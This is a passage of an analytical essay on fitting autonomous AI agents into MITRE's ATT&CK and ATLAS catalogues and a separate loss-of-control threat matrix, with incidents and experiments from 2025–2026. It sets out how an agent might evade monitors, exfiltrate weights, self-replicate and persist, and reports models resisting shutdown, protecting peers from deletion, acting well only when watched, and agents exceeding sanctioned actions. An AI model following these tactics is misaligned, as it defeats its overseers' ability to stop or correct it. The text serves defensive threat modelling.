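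CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, sees less need for new vocabulary. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) states that software for running attacks with AI agents does "not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers, only their speed and scale. Google's analysts reached much the same view in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

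CISA is right about the individual steps, and its advice to patch quickly and limit permissions follows from that. But it also tells defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity, and a list of techniques doesn't record an attack's speed. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, an opinion piece by a director at the security vendor Cribl, gives an example. An administrator might look up accounts, collect credentials, move to another system and gather data over several days. If the same account does all of these in quick succession, a defender has reason to investigate.

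### Where orchestration could go

MITRE could make orchestration a technique, which would give it an identifier that defenders could search for. But orchestration serves every tactic, so its entry would belong in every column and reveal little about what an attacker was trying to do at a given moment. ATT&CK already records automation within a single tactic. For instance, MITRE's entry for the espionage campaign includes Automated Collection because Claude gathered data without human direction. But ATT&CK has no equivalent technique for automating the step from one tactic to the next.

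Autonomy could instead be recorded as a property of the attacker. MITRE already writes in its summary of the campaign that the agents worked "with minimal human involvement". This wording is useful to a reader but hard to search or compare, so a standard field would be better. The field should describe the campaign rather than the group, because the same group may direct one operation closely and leave the next to a model. Filling it in would often be difficult. Anthropic could read the attackers' instructions to Claude, but a victim usually sees only the resulting activity and has to infer autonomy from its speed and pattern.

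The most natural place is a description of how the steps connect. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense maintains a tool for this, Attack Flow, and introduces it with a 2015 remark by John Lambert: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." The complaint that lists miss the connections is therefore much older than AI agents. Analysts use the tool to draw an intrusion as a sequence of actions, conditions and decision points (Cunningham and Robbins, *Attack Flow*, 2026). The drawing shows what made each step possible and where a defender could have interrupted it.

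Besides diagramming the sequence, the analyst would have to note who or what made each decision. Otherwise, the diagram of the espionage campaign could look the same as if people had carried it out by hand in the same order. The analyst would attribute most decisions in that campaign to Claude and a few, including the three approvals, to people. At Hugging Face, the analyst would attribute them all to AI agents. This difference matters in practice because an attack has to wait for a person at each approval step.

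This combination would record more than a new technique could. It is compatible with the "cross-cutting categories" that Guru and colleagues propose for behaviour that links several techniques, though they do not specify what the categories would contain.

### MITRE's changes since June 2026

When Guru and colleagues published the study, they said they were discussing possible changes with MITRE. By then, MITRE ATT&CK already included the espionage campaign as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* in version 19, which came out in April.

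MITRE's release notes for version 20, which followed in October, announce new "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid for security students, lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the additions. In prompt injection, an attacker feeds a model instructions that make it misbehave, so these entries cover attacks on AI systems, not the way a model links the stages of an attack. MITRE has not adopted cross-cutting categories. Version 20 added no tactics, and its release notes give counts for the same kinds of entry as those for version 19.

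MITRE has some reason to be careful about adding a simple label for AI orchestration, because the label may soon apply to most serious attackers. The espionage group had to build its own software in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by late 2026 criminals and state groups were using ready-made frameworks such as ARTEX, which manage teams of agents through most stages of an intrusion. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, as of September, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Two months later, Google expected sophisticated attacks of that kind within three to six months. If that forecast is right, recording which decisions people still made will distinguish attackers better than noting that they used an AI agent.

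## MITRE ATLAS, where the AI system is the target

MITRE built ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks involving AI, for cases where somebody attacks an AI system, rather than cases where a model attacks its operator. Seven of the catalogue's 16 tactics would still make sense with the model as the attacker, while the other nine would need rewording or become pointless. As of July 2026, ATLAS contained no cases of a model attacking on its own.

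### The catalogue

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a data file released in July, contains 16 tactics, 68 case studies and 37 mitigations (recommended defences). Fourteen of the tactics refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK, and the other two are specific to AI. In AI Model Access, the attacker gains some way to query, inspect or influence a model. In AI Attack Staging, the attacker prepares an attack on a particular model, for instance by training a similar model to practise on.

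MITRE added Privilege Escalation and Credential Access to ATLAS in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024, and Lateral Movement in October 2025. Some commentators were still wrongly writing in 2026 that ATLAS lacked the last two.

ATLAS still does not address rogue AI directly, a gap that Trend Micro, a security company, pointed out in a 2024 series on rogue AI. A paper from the same year proposed reorganising ATLAS by each attack's effect on the model, but this would not have filled the gap because the model would still have been the target.

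### Three grades of evidence

Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each technique by the evidence behind it. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting. It is "demonstrated" if it has worked on a realistic system or in a red-team exercise, where friendly testers play the attacker. It is "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

All three grades appear within one technique, AI Agent Tool Poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a tool that an agent relies on. MITRE grades tampering with the tool's code as realized. In the real case, an attacker published a copy of a tool that lets agents send email through the Postmark service, waited until it had over 1,000 downloads a week, and released an update that secretly copied every email to themselves. MITRE grades hiding instructions in a tool's description as demonstrated, and having the tool return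 manipulative results as only feasible.

A technique can be graded "Realized" without a successful attack. Deploy AI Agent and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation both have that grade, but the only incident in the catalogue that closely matches them is a July 2025 attack on Amazon Q, a programming assistant. An intruder added code that would have launched an agent with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon unknowingly shipped the code to customers, but a syntax error stopped it from running, so the grade seems to rest on a failed attempt.

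The grades would mean less for a model than for a human attacker. Analysts can assume that some human attacker will be willing to use any technique that works. If researchers instruct a model to break out of its sandbox and it succeeds, they learn that it can, but not that it would try unasked. A grade for models would have to state whether anyone told the model to attack. Nobody told the agents that broke into Hugging Face to do so, which makes that incident stronger evidence than any demonstration on request. Yet under MITRE's definition, their techniques would count as realized only if MITRE accepted a model as a threat actor.

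### Who attacks in the case studies

Of the 68 case studies, 18 are incidents and 50 are exercises, mostly by security researchers. MITRE names an actor and a target for each, then breaks the attack into steps. Each step has a tactic, a technique and a link to the next step, so ATLAS preserves the order of events, which Anthropic's data on banned accounts seem to have lost. ATLAS has no field for who or what chose each step.

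No case study has a model as its actor. In nine of the 18 incidents, the actor is unknown. The known actors include the Russian state-backed group APT28, users of the 4chan forum, and a fraudster who wore wigs to pass identity checks. The companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are also listed as actors. Anthropic accused them of using about 24,000 accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers.

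Some ATLAS cases come closer than others to treating the AI model as the adversary. In one exercise, researchers built a worm called Morris II that AI email assistants spread to one another without anyone clicking on anything, though the assistants are following text that the researchers wrote. In another case, language models recommend software packages that do not exist. The mistake is the model's own, but it does harm only if a person publishes malicious software under the invented name. MITRE lists the actors in this case as the two security companies that investigated the problem.

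The Hugging Face attack is also missing, but this is weak evidence of MITRE's intentions because the newest entries in the July file date from the 31st, only ten days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS is now released monthly, so a later release may include the attack.

MITRE does not limit ATLAS to attacks on AI. One case study describes LAMEHUG, malware that APT28 used against Ukraine's security and defence sector. The malware used a language model as a tool to write commands for infected computers. But MITRE put the espionage campaign that used Claude Code in ATT&CK, not among ATLAS's case studies. The division between the two catalogues is therefore unclear for attacks that use AI as a tool, and neither has a settled place for AI as the attacker.

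### What an agent could skip

An exercise from June 2025 shows how much of a typical ATLAS case would no longer apply if the agent were the attacker. Researchers at Zenity built a customer service agent that read incoming email, looked up customers' records and wrote to the right consultant. They then attacked it from outside by sending it email. MITRE divides the attack into 14 steps.

The researchers spent the first 11 steps finding the agent, reaching it, learning what it could do and redirecting it. They got the data only in the last three, when the agent retrieved a file of customer accounts, retrieved the customer records and emailed everything to them.

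An agent with the same aim would need only those three steps. It already knows which tools it has and doesn't need to be tricked into using them. All three steps would use permissions that the operator had granted for the agent's job. A defender who relied on early signs of an attack, such as a strange email or somebody probing the agent with questions, would have nothing to detect. The remaining defences are to limit how many records the agent can retrieve at once and to check where its emails go.

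### Replacing the adversary with the model

MITRE opens each tactic's definition with a sentence about what the adversary is trying to do. The table below extends the comparison to every tactic by replacing "the adversary" with "the model" in that sentence, assuming the model is an agent running on its operator's own systems. A tactic passes unchanged if the new sentence describes something the model would still have to do and that a defender could look for.

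| Tactic | What the adversary is trying to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information about the AI system to plan operations | Needs rewriting | The model is part of that system, and would need to learn about its operator and overseers |
| Resource Development | Establish resources to support operations | Unchanged | A model also needs accounts and computing power |
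| Initial Access | Gain access to the AI system | Comes free | The operator starts the model inside the system |
| AI Model Access | Gain some level of access to an AI model | Loses its sense | The model has no need to gain access to itself |
| Execution | Run malicious code | Comes free | The operator already lets the agent run code |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold through AI artifacts or software | Needs rewriting | The model may want to stay in operation or preserve its aims, not just its access |
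| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions | Unchanged | The operator's grant has limits that the model may want to exceed |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection by AI-enabled security software | Unchanged | An AI monitor that checks the agent's work is such software |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | Unchanged | Other accounts can reach things that the agent's own cannot |
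| Discovery | Figure out the AI environment | Unchanged | The model may not know what lies beyond its task |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the AI environment | Unchanged | The operator may have confined the agent to a few machines |
| Collection | Gather AI artifacts and related information | Needs rewriting | Gathering information is often the agent's job, and its own weights are one of the artifacts |
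| AI Attack Staging | Tailor an attack to the target system | Needs rewriting | The target would have to be another model, such as a monitor |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised AI systems to control them | Needs rewriting | The model has no outside controller, but may coordinate with other instances |
| Exfiltration | Steal AI artifacts or information about the AI system | Needs rewriting | The thief and the stolen artifact may be the same model |
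| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in or destroy AI systems and data | Unchanged | An agent can do this with the access it has |

The third, fourth and fifth tactics are the three that an agent achieves without effort or that no longer make sense. They cover the stage where an outsider breaks in and starts to run code. The five tactics in the table from Privilege Escalation to Lateral Movement apply unchanged. They concern what an intruder does after getting in, and an agent starts inside.

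Both of ATLAS's AI-specific tactics fail the test. MITRE has added four tactics since 2023, all with counterparts in ATT&CK, and three of them pass. These additions have made ATLAS more like ATT&CK and more useful for describing a hostile model, although MITRE made them with other attackers in mind.

Persistence needs rewriting because it describes keeping a foothold, which many of a model's possible aims may not require. MITRE notes that attackers often persist by leaving behind poisoned training data or a manipulated model, which gives a human intruder lasting influence over the victim's system. A model with a lasting aim might tamper with the same training data so that its successor shared that aim. The aim would then survive even if the original model lost all its access or was deleted.

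With Exfiltration, the loss depends on who takes the model. When a person steals it, the company loses a trade secret, but its own copy continues to work under its control. A model that copied out its own weights might end up running somewhere else without any safeguards. Encrypting the weights and restricting who can read them would help in both cases, but if the model had copied itself out, the company would have to find and stop a running system as well as deal with the theft.

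Some of the results are debatable. Discovery passes, but it would be a poor basis for an alert because an agent that starts a task by listing files and checking which services are available looks much the same whatever its purpose. Defense Evasion passes only for the narrow aim of avoiding detection. MITRE split the equivalent ATT&CK tactic in April, but ATLAS had not done the same by July, so it has no counterpart to Defense Impairment, the closest match for an agent that switches off security updates.

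The results also depend on whose system the model attacks. A model starts with Initial Access and Execution only inside its operator's own systems. OpenAI's agents had to break into Hugging Face and find a way to run commands there, so both tactics applied to them in the usual sense.

### Techniques that involve agents

In September 2025, MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS that it had developed with Zenity, most of them about AI agents. Many more have followed. Cunningham and Dotter explain the interest in agents by noting that when systems act with less human oversight, adversaries have new opportunities to exploit them.

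The techniques follow the same pattern. In each row below, the attacker is a person or group who manipulates or deploys the agent. The last column gives the closest equivalent for an agent acting alone.

| Technique and date added | What the attacker does | If the agent were the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning, September 2025 | Plants instructions in an agent's memory or conversation | It could leave notes that influence its own later sessions |
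| Modify AI Agent Configuration, September 2025 | Changes the settings that one or more agents use | It could change its own settings and those of other agents |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, September 2025 | Gets an agent to send data out, for example by email | It would use the tool directly |
| Deploy AI Agent, January 2026 | Launches an agent in the victim's systems | It could launch further agents |
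| AI Agent, January 2026 | Uses the victim's agent to receive and carry out commands | It has no outside attacker to take commands from |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning, March 2026 | Tampers with a tool that agents use | It could tamper with a tool that other agents use |

The ATLAS technique Modify AI Agent Configuration applies especially well when the model itself is the adversary. A changed configuration stays in place whoever made it, and MITRE warns that such changes can outlast any single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration. The technique is therefore a closer match than ATT&CK's Persistence for the key material that OpenAI's agents picked up from another run.

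Deploy AI Agent is the only one of the six whose description mentions the agent's own choices. The attacker gives the agent a goal and tools, and the agent decides how to proceed. MITRE warns that this "represents a loss of control for the adversary", but ATLAS has no way to record what happens if the agent then does something the attacker did not want. It would still list the attacker as the actor, even though only the agent chose the behaviour.

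The mitigations have a similar gap. One of them is Generative AI Model Alignment, which for agents means training them to support the organisation's goals and stay within the assigned task. MITRE acknowledges that later training can undo this alignment. ATLAS therefore lists alignment as a defence but has no tactic or technique for a misaligned model.

Other mitigations would work against a hostile model with little change. Least privilege, human approval of serious actions and isolation of the agent's tools limit what the agent can do, whether an attacker or the model itself causes its behaviour. MITRE also recommends running checks on an agent's inputs and outputs outside the agent, which matters even more if the agent itself is the threat. By contrast, written instructions to the model depend on its cooperation. Restricting an agent's tools after it reads untrusted material would not help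 either, because a hostile model can act harmfully without reading any.

### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE had a good opportunity to consider an agent as an attacker in early 2026, when it investigated OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls OpenClaw unique because it can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. MITRE mapped attacks involving OpenClaw onto ATLAS, drew them as sequences and looked for the "chokepoint" techniques that adversaries rely on.

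The ATLAS file has four case studies of OpenClaw from January and February 2026. Sundar calls them incidents, but MITRE classifies all four as exercises, and human researchers were the attackers in each.

Jamieson O'Reilly carried out two of them. He found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet, some without a password, and obtained credentials for other services from them. He also published a poisoned add-on, which 16 users downloaded and ran within eight hours, but it only warned them of the danger. The security company DepthFirst showed that one click on a malicious link could let an attacker switch off OpenClaw's requests for confirmation and run commands on the user's computer. HiddenLayer, another security company, used a web page to plant lasting instructions that put the assistant under an attacker's control.

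These were reasonable cases to study, since anybody could have used the same weaknesses to harm OpenClaw's users. But in all four, somebody has to reach the assistant first, through an exposed panel, an add-on, a link or a web page, so a defender could stop the attack by closing that route. If OpenClaw harmed its user while pursuing a task, there would be no such route to close, and the most likely chokepoint would be the permissions the user had given it. The investigation treated the assistant's independence as making it more valuable to an attacker, but did not test what the assistant might do with that independence if no attacker interfered.

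### One catalogue or two

MITRE could add the model to ATLAS as an actor, or keep ATLAS for attacks on AI and leave hostile models to a separate matrix.

Adding an actor would be easy, because the actor field already holds entries as different as a GitHub username, a research team and "Unknown". Some practitioners already record an AI system as the attacker, without waiting for MITRE to do so. In an advisory on the Hugging Face attack, the security company Deepwatch entered "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" as the intrusion set, a label that normally refers to the activity of a hacking group. The advisory lists the attack's techniques under both ATT&CK and ATLAS.

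With a shared catalogue, analysts could also start their analysis before identifying the attacker. When an agent misbehaves, it may take days to establish whether an outsider planted instructions, another agent made a request or the agent acted alone. With two catalogues, analysts would have to choose one before knowing which applied. They might also need both for one attack. For example, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset, and ATLAS covers poisoned datasets.

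However, rewriting six tactics to suit a hostile model would make them less useful for their current purpose. A company that looks up Exfiltration in ATLAS usually wants to know how outsiders steal models. If the definition also covered models that copy themselves out, the company would have to separate two problems with partly different remedies. The matrix would also still include AI Model Access, a tactic that is irrelevant to models that copy themselves out.

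A separate matrix could start from the goals a model might pursue and leave out the stages the model can skip. Its main weakness is upkeep. ATLAS and ATT&CK come from the same organisation, yet they still differed on Defense Evasion three months after the split. A matrix maintained by another organisation would probably diverge further. The new matrix would also have few incidents to draw on, so many of its entries would rest on experiments or argument.

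MITRE would do best to treat ATLAS's record of attacks separately from its list of tactics. It should accept a model as an actor in the case studies now, and add a field for who directed the model, with "nobody" and "unknown" among the possible answers. Defenders could then search for such cases without MITRE having to change any definitions. Tactics that a hostile model would need but that ATLAS describes badly or not at all belong in a separate matrix. That matrix could refer to the seven unchanged tactics by their identifiers, as ATLAS does with ATT&CK, and define only those that differ.

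## A matrix of tactics for a model that escapes its operator

In April 2026 a security practitioner published *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, the kind of matrix that ATLAS lacks. It uses ATT&CK's structure and treats an AI agent as the attacker throughout, from its first look around the operator's systems to the point where copies of it run on machines that nobody monitors. Later tests have already made several of its 25 entries out of date, but the real incidents of 2026 have resembled its early stages much more than its late ones.

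### The attacker it assumes

The author has led cybersecurity at a growing company and has no formal background in AI safety. The starting point was an intelligent insider, and the author worked through how such an attacker might proceed. Three assumptions describe it:

- The agent is misaligned enough to work actively against its developer's intentions, for instance by evading oversight, copying itself or resisting shutdown.
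- It is at least as capable as the best current models.
- It has no fixed set of permissions, tools or connections, so each technique applies only where the agent has the access that technique requires.

The author also does not specify how strong the operator's defences are. They could be at any of the security levels that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has proposed for protecting model weights.

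The matrix doesn't specify what access the model has, so operators with very different systems can use it and cross out whatever their agents cannot reach. This also makes its ratings hard to apply, since a technique that works against a careless operator may fail against a careful one. The replication stage follows from the goal the matrix assumes, so its inclusion is not evidence that any model would try to copy itself. METR has separately assessed how likely models are to have such goals.

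### Six tactics and four levels of evidence

In Discovery, the agent learns about its surroundings, its permissions and any credentials within reach. In Defence Evasion, it tries to keep monitors and people from noticing or stopping what it does. In Resource Acquisition, it obtains money, computing power, information or human help. In Exfiltration, it moves data, including its own weights, out of the operator's systems. In Replication, it sets up working copies of itself elsewhere, and in Persistence, it keeps operating despite efforts to remove it. The tactics roughly escalate in this order, but an agent may pursue several at once.

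Each technique has one of four levels. "Full" means that agents have completed the whole technique, and "partial" means that they have performed part of it. "Theoretical" means that other writers have suggested it, and "proposed" means that it is the author's own idea.

| Tactic | Full | Partial | Theoretical | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defence Evasion | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
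| Resource Acquisition | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Exfiltration | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Replication | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Persistence | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

All six forecasts fall under the last two tactics, which cover an agent that is leaving or has left. ATLAS's grades distinguish research settings from real incidents, but this matrix can give both the same label. The author warns that most of the evidence comes from controlled tests, and that researchers had often told the agent to do what they were measuring.

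Some of the ratings are also generous. All four full ratings cite the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code. According to the matrix, agents in that campaign removed data "without human oversight", but the group's operators had to approve the final choice of what to take. The levels are also slightly inconsistent. Agents scored close to zero on both command and control and recursive replication (copies making further copies), yet the author rates the first partial and the second theoretical.

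### What changes from ATT&CK

The matrix keeps ATT&CK's format, with tactics as columns, techniques beneath them, and evidence and countermeasures for each technique. But it has far fewer columns, and it reduces several of ATT&CK's tactics to single techniques.

| ATT&CK tactic | Place in the matrix |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Execution | Absent; the agent starts inside and already runs code |
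| Discovery | Still a tactic |
| Stealth, Defense Impairment | Combined under ATT&CK's former name, Defence Evasion |
| Credential Access | A technique under Discovery |
| Privilege Escalation | Absent as a tactic, though other techniques cover parts of it |
| Resource Development, Collection | Merged into Resource Acquisition |
| Exfiltration | Still a tactic, and now includes the agent's own weights |
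| Lateral Movement | Closest to a technique under Replication |
| Command and Control | A technique under Persistence |
| Persistence | Still a tactic, with a new meaning |
| Impact | Absent |

The most serious omission is the Impact tactic. The matrix stops once the agent is running and hard to remove, so it doesn't cover what the agent might do next or what damage it could do without escaping. An agent could delete its operator's backups, for example, without exfiltrating or replicating anything, and a company that planned with this matrix alone would be unprepared for that kind of sabotage.

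Resource acquisition is a larger tactic here than in ATT&CK, and it comes later. ATT&CK puts Resource Development before the break-in, because a human group can buy servers and open accounts in advance with its own money. An agent starts with only what its operator gave it, so it must acquire the rest during the operation. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which considers how public information might reveal a loss of control, adds that an AI's capability, unlike a human attacker's, grows with its computing power, and that the extra capability helps it obtain more. A gang that rents twice as many servers can attack more victims, but its members don't become more skilled. The effect is limited for a model too, because extra hardware lets it run more copies or work longer on a problem but doesn't change its weights.

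Replication needs its own stage because the attacker is software. A human intruder who takes over another computer is still somewhere else, and Lateral Movement describes that well enough. But once a copy of a model has its weights, the programs that run them and suitable hardware on an outside machine, it no longer depends on the operator. Before that, the operator can end the attack by switching the model off. Afterwards, as the author points out, the cloud companies whose machines the model is using may be the only organisations able to see or stop it.

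According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), DeepMind's June 2026 taxonomy, TRAIT&R, also follows ATT&CK closely and adapts it to models deployed inside a company.

### Exfiltration

The matrix rates theft of an organisation's data as full but copying of the model's own weights as partial, because models had copied weights past simple security but struggled with layered defences. Much of the evidence comes from *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of 86 tasks on which researchers tested five leading models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says the benchmark tests the components of replication and not the whole process. A model that fails some components probably can't replicate, but passing them all would not prove that it could.

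Newer tests concern willingness more than ability. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) studied whether eight models would protect another model from deletion or shutdown without being asked. In one scenario, the model under test is told to move only recent files off a server that is about to close, so it should leave behind the other model's weights, which are older. Gizmodo's *LLMs will protect each other if threatened, study finds* reports that Gemini 3 Pro copied out the weights of a friendly peer 97% of the time.

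*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the original eight models, also found that in most scenarios models did more to protect a peer with a good record of cooperation. The exact rates were less stable, and for Gemini 3 Flash they differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The paper also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. The models skewed their evaluations about as much for the human, which counts against the idea that AI systems have a special loyalty to each other.

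The matrix defines weight exfiltration as an agent copying "its own" weights. These tests suggest that definition is too narrow, because an operator who keeps a model away from its own weights must also check which other models can reach them. The tests don't justify raising the rating, though, because the model's job already gave it access to the weight files, so the tests didn't measure its ability to defeat a developer's security.

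The replicators also tested OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose training stages are public. Between the earliest and final versions they tested, its rate of copying out weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but its rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. The total across all the misbehaviours they measured hardly changed. A team that tested only for weight exfiltration would have thought the training had worked.

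This stage is unnecessary for a model whose weights anyone can download. A copy on an outside machine can fetch them from a website, so the step from exfiltration to replication is much shorter than for a model whose weights a company keeps secret.

### Replication

The ratings for replication became outdated almost immediately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported over 1,000 experiments at Palisade Research. The researchers told an agent to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. The server ran a website they had built with a single weakness that was fairly easy to exploit. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

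| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
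| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights and installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Leaving out refusals suits the matrix because it assumes a willing attacker. A company that wants to know what an ordinary agent would do when given such an instruction would need to count refusals, which lowers GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15%.

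Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the server in all 36 runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 35 of the 36 runs it didn't refuse. The improvement from 6% to 81% therefore came entirely from the steps after the break-in, moving the weights and getting the copy to run. This supports the decision to separate replication from the hacking that precedes it, since an operator who tracked only hacking ability would have missed the improvement.

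Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. Starting from copies that agents had already set up, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded against a second server in 10 of 114 runs (9%) and against a third in 6 of 94 (6%), excluding refusals. Combined with the 19% success rate against the first server, these rates imply that an unbroken chain of three would happen about once in a thousand times if each agent had one try. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed an unbroken chain across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. Machines powerful enough to run that model rent for about $1 to $2 an hour.

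The researchers gave these agents the targets' addresses, made sure the machines had suitable hardware and left out the defences a real company would have. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with enough computing power is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Most importantly, the agents were following instructions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, records that success on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% in two years, but records no evidence of a model attempting self-replication spontaneously.

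### Persistence

The matrix defines persistence as an agent's continued operation despite attempts to terminate, contain or remove it, whereas ATT&CK defines it as continued access. The definitions differ because a human intruder who loses a stolen password can try to steal another, but an agent cannot try again once its operator shuts it down, unless a copy exists elsewhere. The matrix's persistence techniques include resisting shutdown, keeping dormant backup copies and adapting to run on cheaper hardware.

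Besides finding every copy of the agent, responders would need a way to shut it down that it could not interfere with, so the author recommends physical shutdown methods.

Researchers have mostly tested a milder behaviour, failing to stop when told. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and observed the response. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8% on the software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers.

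The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In some, they hid stop requests in files the agent was reading, and the agent should ignore these requests. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
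| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without the check, much of the apparent resistance was probably doubt about who had sent the request. Fable 5 is the clearest case. An agent that stops for anybody is also vulnerable, since an outsider can disable it with a planted message. But doubt doesn't explain everything, because 61% of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions came after the agent had confirmed the signature. The most common reason agents gave there was that the task came first. In nearly a fifth of cases, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than defiance.

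None of this behaviour counts as survival as the matrix defines it. The agents were acting to finish their tasks, and each test ended when the agent answered, so it couldn't show whether the agent would then hide or spread. Potter and colleagues tested something closer, a scenario in which the model could change a setting that controlled shutdown. According to Gizmodo, Gemini 3 Flash did so 99.7% of the time to protect a friendly peer model rather than itself.

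The matrix has no entry for access that outlasts the agents that gained it, as happened at OpenAI. A second case became known in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. One agent left public instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them.

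### The ratings after the 2026 evidence

Under the author's own definitions, five of the eight techniques below deserve a higher rating than they had in April.

| Technique | April 2026 | Since then | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Compute Acquisition | Partial | Full | Agents attacked Hugging Face from a cloud sandbox they had taken over |
| Funds Acquisition | Partial | Partial | Claude Mythos 5 looked for money online without success |
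| Model Weight Exfiltration | Partial | Partial | The tests used files within easy reach |
| Replication onto Compute | Partial | Full | Agents set up working copies on weak servers |
| Host Propagation | Partial | Full | The same agents broke into the servers themselves |
| Recursive Replication | Theoretical | Partial | Copies made further copies, on targets that researchers had chosen |
| Shutdown Resistance | Partial | Partial | Agents kept working or changed a setting, with no responders to outlast |
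| Command and Control | Partial | Full | Agents directed captured servers at Hugging Face |

A full rating can mean very different things. Agents hijacked computing power in a real attack that nobody had ordered, but they made working copies of a model only in a laboratory, when asked to. As with ATLAS's grades, a single scale does not show this difference.

The purpose of a technique matters too, as one model's attempt to find money shows. Anthropic describes the attempt in an assessment of four incidents in which a configuration error let Claude models reach the real internet during hacking exercises. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider. The matrix lists funds as a step towards independence, but Mythos 5 was looking for money to get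 a phone number for its exercise.

### Records and forecasts

The main objection to the matrix is that it is partly a forecast, whereas ATT&CK mostly records what attackers have done. Six entries in the matrix had not been demonstrated, and the evidence for many of the others came from laboratory tests. Somebody can always imagine another technique to add, and there is no record of incidents to show which techniques deserve attention first.

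The usual reply is that waiting for incidents would mean acting too late. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that organisations may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace them or recover from them. They also doubt that researchers can responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviours, so the evidence may stay weak even if the danger is real. Copies may also spread faster than companies detect them. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. In that time, a chain of copies could pass through hundreds of machines if every attempt succeeded, although most attempts in the tests failed.

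Even careful reviews of the evidence lag behind new results. The review that Uuk and colleagues published in October 2026 covers 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It rates autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies on it disagreed, but Air and colleagues had published their results five months before the review appeared. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that combining the relevant abilities over long periods in the real world was beyond current systems, but in July OpenAI's agents combined several of them for days.

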